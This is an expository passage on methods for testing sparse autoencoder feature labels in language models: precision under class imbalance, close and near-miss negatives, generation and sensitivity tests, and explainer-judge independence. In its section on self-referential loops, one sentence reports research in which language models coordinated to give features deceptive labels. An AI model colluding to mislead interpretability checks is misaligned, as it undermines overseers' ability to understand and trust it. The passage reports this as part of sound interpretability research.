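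The researchers' preparation of the texts also favours cues. If they kept the first 64 tokens of each solution, as their description suggests, the reasoning set would contain many announcements such as "First, I need to" and relatively little deduction. The two reasoning datasets also yielded mostly different features. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 were the same, so many candidates probably reflect the style or subject of one dataset.

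Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features that this kind of comparison selects. They don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis that needs testing, and the evidence supports this recommendation even if the definition is too strict.

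Later work suggests that the unit of text matters. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) trained SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens, and looked for a separate feature for each of five relations, including planning, induction and backtracking. It chose features that were more active on one relation than on the other four or on ordinary text, so vocabulary common to all reasoning couldn't give a feature a high rank. It then tested them on passages rewritten to keep the relation but remove its verbal cues. For backtracking, a chunk-level feature detected 66% of these passages, while the two token-level SAEs used for comparison detected fewer than 5%. This result covers only one relation, and the feature still missed about a third of the passages, so it would not meet the paraphrase condition that Ma and colleagues set.

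## Testing a proposed difference on new inputs

On fresh texts from the same corpus, the label "worked solution" for the "wait" feature would again fit about 95% of activating texts and 2% of non-activating ones. How good that result is depends on the mix of texts in the test.

### The effect of class balance

Suppose a researcher tests the label "worked solution" on 100 new texts that activate the feature and 100 new texts that don't. The label fits 95 of the activating texts and 2 of the others, so its precision is 95/97, or about 98%.

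Ordinary text has a very different mix. If the feature fires in one context in a thousand, a million contexts contain 1,000 active ones, and the label fits 950 of them. It also fits 2% of the other 999,000, which is 19,980:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{950}{950 + 19{,}980} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other mixes. The third column gives the largest share of silent texts that a label with the same recall could fit and still have 90% precision. The last column gives the number of random silent texts needed to show with 95% confidence that the label meets that limit, if it fits none of them.

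| Share of contexts that activate the feature | Precision of "worked solution" | Limit on $f$ for 90% precision | Random silent texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (a balanced test) | 98% | 1 in 9.5 | 27 |
| 1 in 100 | 32% | 1 in 940 | 2,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 1 in 9,500 | 28,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 in 95,000 | 280,000 |

AUROC and balanced accuracy ignore the mix, as did the score from the 2022 verifier. They give this label 0.965 in every row.

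A very large random test would have a different problem, the judge's errors. Suppose a label is exactly right, but the judge recognises it in only 95% of activating texts and wrongly accepts 1% of silent ones. For a feature that fires once in a thousand contexts, the label's measured precision would be about 9%. Judges do wrongly accept examples. EleutherAI's fuzzing test highlighted the correct tokens in 50 texts per feature and randomly chosen wrong tokens in another 20. The judge largely failed to reject the wrong ones, so its score mostly reflected how often it accepted the correct ones.

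It takes less work to start from the label and look only at texts that fit it. "Worked solution" fits about 2% of contexts, so a judge would have to read about 4,800 texts to find 100 that fit. Only about five of those would activate the feature, which is enough to reject the label. For a label like "the word *stop*", a keyword search can collect the texts without a judge. If a label fits very few texts, most of those an unreliable judge collects won't actually fit it, so a person or a better model should check them before anyone counts activations.

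### Close sentences as test negatives

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi argue that automatic labels are too broad and don't account for features with several triggers. They select negative sentences by similarity, because close negatives are more likely than random ones to falsify a label. They also build labels from separate components and revise them step by step in a tree. They report that the component format and the tree improve the labels, and that testing on close negatives exposes biases in existing labelling methods.

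A label's score on close negatives doesn't determine its precision either. In the "stop" corpus, 50 passages activate the feature, but the broad label "the word *stop*" also wrongly accepts all 950 silent passages that contain the word, so its precision is 50/1,000, or 5%. If there were only five such silent passages, the label would still accept every close negative, but its precision would be 50/55, or 91%. The test shows that the label is wrong somewhere, but how much the error lowers precision depends on how common the close negatives are.

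A researcher can recover the precision by recording how the close negatives were drawn. Let $h$ be the share of silent inputs that belong to the close group, $f_{\text{close}}$ the share of that group that fits the label, and $f_{\text{rest}}$ the share of all other silent inputs that does. Then

$$f = h\,f_{\text{close}} + (1-h)\,f_{\text{rest}}.$$

For the broad label, $f_{\text{close}} = 1$, $f_{\text{rest}} = 0$ and $h \approx 0.00095$, which gives the correct precision of 5%. Here, a couple of dozen close negatives are enough to estimate $f_{\text{close}}$, and $h$ comes from a word count. This works only if the close negatives are a random sample from a group that the researcher can count, such as all passages that don't activate the feature but are above some similarity to one that does. The ten nearest neighbours of each activating text are not such a sample, so it is better to report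 the scores on random and close negatives separately than to pool them.

Close negatives also depend on what the corpus contains. They would rule out the label "worked solution", since the sentences most like an activating solution will include other solutions without the word "wait". If every solution in the corpus contained the word, a search would find no such negatives, and someone would have to write or edit a text to test the two properties separately.

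The component format helps with features that have several unrelated triggers, which no choice of negatives can do. A label with one component for each trigger can reach a recall of 1, and its false positives are at most the sum of the components' own. Each component can also be tested separately, which reveals a vague component even when the others are precise. However, a label could have a component for every example the explainer was given. It would fit those examples perfectly but miss much of what activates the feature elsewhere, so the test needs new activating texts as well as good negatives.

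Revising in a tree means trying several revisions of the same label, so one bad revision needn't end the search. It also requires scoring more labels, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate a label's true accuracy. Suppose 16 labels each have a true accuracy of 0.80, and the researcher scores each on 100 texts. A single score has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 16 scores will average about 0.87, seven points above the true accuracy. Scoring the winning label once more on texts not used in the search removes this bias.

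### Neighbouring features and near misses

An SAE can also supply hard negatives for its own features. EleutherAI noted that a feature's neighbours, whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity with its own, often activate in similar contexts. Texts that activate a neighbour can therefore test whether the feature's label is precise enough. The idea comes from *feature splitting*, where a larger dictionary has several specific features in place of one general one. For example, suppose separate features respond to "don't stop", "please stop" and "bus stop". If the first were labelled "the word *stop*", texts that activate the other two would show that the label is too broad.

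Neighbouring features often activate on the same text, and a text that activates both is not a valid negative example. EleutherAI acknowledged that its method didn't thoroughly account for this, and relied on other scores in its main comparisons. Filtering out texts that activate both features would fix the problem. Another weakness is that the decoder direction describes what a feature adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines which inputs activate it, so two features with similar decoder directions may activate on different inputs. The test can also only find confusions between features that are in the dictionary.

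A label can fail this test even when no better short label exists. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe *incoherent splitting*, where two features divide one concept without a meaningful boundary. For example, two features might each respond to an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. Texts that activate one would then fit the other's label, "mathematical terms", without activating it, and no short label could separate the two features. Someone looking at either feature alone would not notice the problem, because its activating texts all look alike. Kim and colleagues therefore have people compare the activating texts of similar features before judging any labels.

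Hard negatives can also come from just below the activation threshold. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies an SAE in which a feature counts as active only if its value exceeds about 1.6. A text that reaches 1.5 doesn't activate the feature, but the network treats it almost the same as one that reaches 1.7. If the label fits the text at 1.7 but not the one at 1.5, it probably describes something close to the real boundary.

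A text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature is harder to interpret than the reverse. A label for politeness may fit a mildly polite text whose activation falls below the threshold, and counting that text as a false positive penalises the label for where the threshold is. In a top-k SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, a feature may also have zero activation because the text activated other features more. Plotting the share of texts that fit the label against the activation before thresholding is more informative than a single score on near misses. If the share falls steadily as the activation falls, the label describes something graded. If the share is as high for texts far below the threshold as for texts above it, the label is too broad.

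### Text written to fit a label

The tests described so far use existing text. A *generation test* has a language model write new text from the label and measures whether that text activates the feature. EleutherAI ran this test on 300 labels of features in an SAE for GPT-2, asking for ten texts per label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests that either the generator was poor or the label omitted necessary context.

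The share of generated texts that activate the feature measures the label's precision on those texts, which can differ from its precision in the corpus. Given the label "the word *stop*", a generator might write "don't stop" in six of ten texts because the phrase is common. The label would score 60%, although its precision in the corpus is 5%. The test also can't detect a label that is too narrow. All ten texts generated from "*stop* after *don't*" would activate the feature, but none would show that "won't stop" does too. Asking for texts that fit the label in as many different ways as possible helps only when the label is too broad.

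SASC, a method that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares responses to text that fits the label with responses to text that doesn't. The difference

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[a(x) \mid d \text{ true}] - \mathbb{E}[a(x) \mid d \text{ false}]$$

takes the strength of activation into account, but the size of $\Delta$ can be misleading for a sparse feature. Suppose the "stop" feature has an activation of 8 on each of the 50 passages that activate it and zero elsewhere. Its standard deviation over the corpus is then only about 0.057. Texts for the broad label that activated it at the corpus rate of 5% would have a mean activation of 0.4, which is seven standard deviations. This looks overwhelming for a label that is wrong 95 times out of 100. The correct label would reach 141 standard deviations, so $\Delta$ still ranks the two correctly, but a large value alone says little about precision.

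If the texts that don't fit the label are about unrelated subjects, the feature will be inactive on nearly all of them whatever the label is, so comparing them with the texts that do fit adds almost nothing to the generation test. To detect that the label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, for example, at least one of the texts that don't fit it has to be something like "won't stop".

Writing new texts is most efficient when there are two rival labels, because only an input that fits one and not the other can distinguish them. The labels "the word *stop*" and "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" give different predictions for 950 passages in a million. A researcher would have to draw about 3,150 random passages to have a 95% chance of seeing one of these, but could write "please stop" in a second. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent called SAGE around this approach. It proposes several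 explanations for each feature, designs experiments to test them, and revises them based on the activations.

### Is the label wrong, or is the feature unreliable?

A generated text may fail to activate a feature because the label is wrong, or because the feature doesn't activate on some inputs that look just like its activating ones. One known cause of the second problem is *feature absorption*, where a general feature such as "maths" doesn't activate on some texts because a more specific one, such as "algebra", activates instead.

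Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using labels at all.

1. Collect 15 activating excerpts for the feature, ten of them with the highest activations, and keep about ten tokens on either side of the active one.
2. Show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind, in a single request.
3. Run the new texts through the model. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share that activate it.

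They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per feature, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, though the 23 almost certainly did not.

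To check whether generated texts failed to activate a feature because the texts were bad, human annotators compared texts with the feature's real activating excerpts without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. All 16 texts written for a different feature got one of the two lowest ratings.

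These results show that the texts looked right to people, but people can miss a condition the network responds to. Annotators who saw several examples of "don't stop" might accept "please stop" as another example. Low sensitivity could therefore mean that the feature is erratic, or that it responds reliably to something people have trouble noticing.

The study covers fairly common features that need little context. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in two million tokens, and features that often failed to activate on their own shortened excerpts. These filters removed 79% of the sampled features for the million-feature SAE, but only 51% for the SAE with 65,000 features. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the wider SAEs' features were more heavily selected.

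One of their preliminary findings was that the generated texts were less likely to activate the feature when they added an automatic label to the prompt. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general, which evidently left out conditions present in the examples.

Running both tests on the same feature would therefore be useful. If texts written from the examples activate it and texts written from the label don't, the label is probably too broad. If neither set does, a better label may not help. High sensitivity doesn't support any particular label, though. A generator that copies pictures of cats in cartons will produce more pictures of cats in cartons, which would activate a feature for cartons as well as a feature for cats.

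De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead generate text from the feature's direction alone, without examples or a label. They trained a language model to write text whose activations in another model point as closely as possible in a given direction. With eight attempts per feature, the trained model's text activated 89% of 512 SAE features, and for about 30% it produced a higher activation than any text in a corpus of ten million tokens. If a text strongly activates the feature but doesn't fit the label, that is evidence against the label, and the text may be of a kind the corpus lacks.

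Such texts are a poor basis for writing labels. Labels that an explainer wrote from them matched only 38% of held-out activating excerpts, compared with 71% for labels written from corpus text. The labels from these texts also matched fewer of the negatives, so they were too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the texts, since their training rewards the single best one. The method also failed to activate 6.5% of the features in 64 attempts. This failure is not evidence that a feature's label is wrong, particularly if the label describes lists, tables or other layouts, where the method failed most.

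### When the same model or the same negatives do both jobs

A test is less independent than it seems if its inputs were chosen in the same way as those used to write the label. If the explainer saw random silent inputs and the judge tests the label on more of them, labels score well for rejecting the kind of input they were written to reject. This may have favoured random negatives in Meissen and colleagues' comparison, which scored every label on random silent images. Using close negatives for both writing and testing would favour close negatives instead. If labels written with close sentences also score better on, say, texts from neighbouring features, the improvement is more likely to be general.

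The individual inputs should differ too, and preferably the documents they come from, because two excerpts from one article share a subject and a style. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses one set of Wikipedia articles for writing labels and another for testing them, each with about half a million tokens and no overlap with the SAE's training sample. Because all the text comes from Wikipedia, this separation can't expose a label that holds only for encyclopaedia articles. The reasoning features that Ma, Liang and colleagues rejected show that a difference can hold across thousands of texts and still fail on a few rewritten ones.

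When one model is both explainer and judge, the judge may understand a label as the explainer meant it, although a person wouldn't. An explainer might describe "don't stop" and "won't stop" as "expressions of determination". A judge with the same associations could pick out the right texts, so the label would score well even though a human reader would learn very little from it. Kim and colleagues call using one model for both roles a self-referential loop, and cite research in which language models coordinated to give features deceptive labels. The arrangement is common, and Parkhamchuk and Payne used it in *Automating interpretability with agents*.

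A label's score can depend on which model writes it and which model judges it. *Massive Activations* compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained after removing one dominant direction from the activations. On the 100 most important features of Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, the ordinary SAE's labels had an AUROC of 0.551 when Qwen wrote them and Mistral judged, and 0.669 with the roles reversed. The modified SAE's labels scored 0.732 and 0.743, so its advantage fell from 0.18 to 0.07. Swapping the models changes both roles at once, so it isn't clear whether Qwen wrote worse labels or Mistral was worse at applying them. Testing all four combinations of writer and judge would show which, and whether either model gives its own labels higher scores.

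EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B as both explainer and judge in most experiments but, reassuringly, found that Claude judged the same labels similarly on the detection test. It also gave the judge random labels to measure how well it could score without relevant information. Any of these tests could easily include this control.

Generation tests avoid part of the problem because the network's activation determines the score. The language model that writes the texts still has to interpret the label, so it should come from a different model family than the explainer.

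Kim and colleagues instead treat agreement as a sign of reliability. They have three explainers label each feature, then score the labels with three measures. People inspect selected features and decide whether a failure comes from the label or the feature. A classifier trained on their decisions then makes the same judgment for the rest of the 16,384 features. Kim and colleagues warn that the explainers may share biases, which is why they also use several measures. The explainers may also share evidence. If all three have seen the same pictures of cats in cartons, they may well agree on "cat", but their agreement would provide no evidence beyond those pictures.
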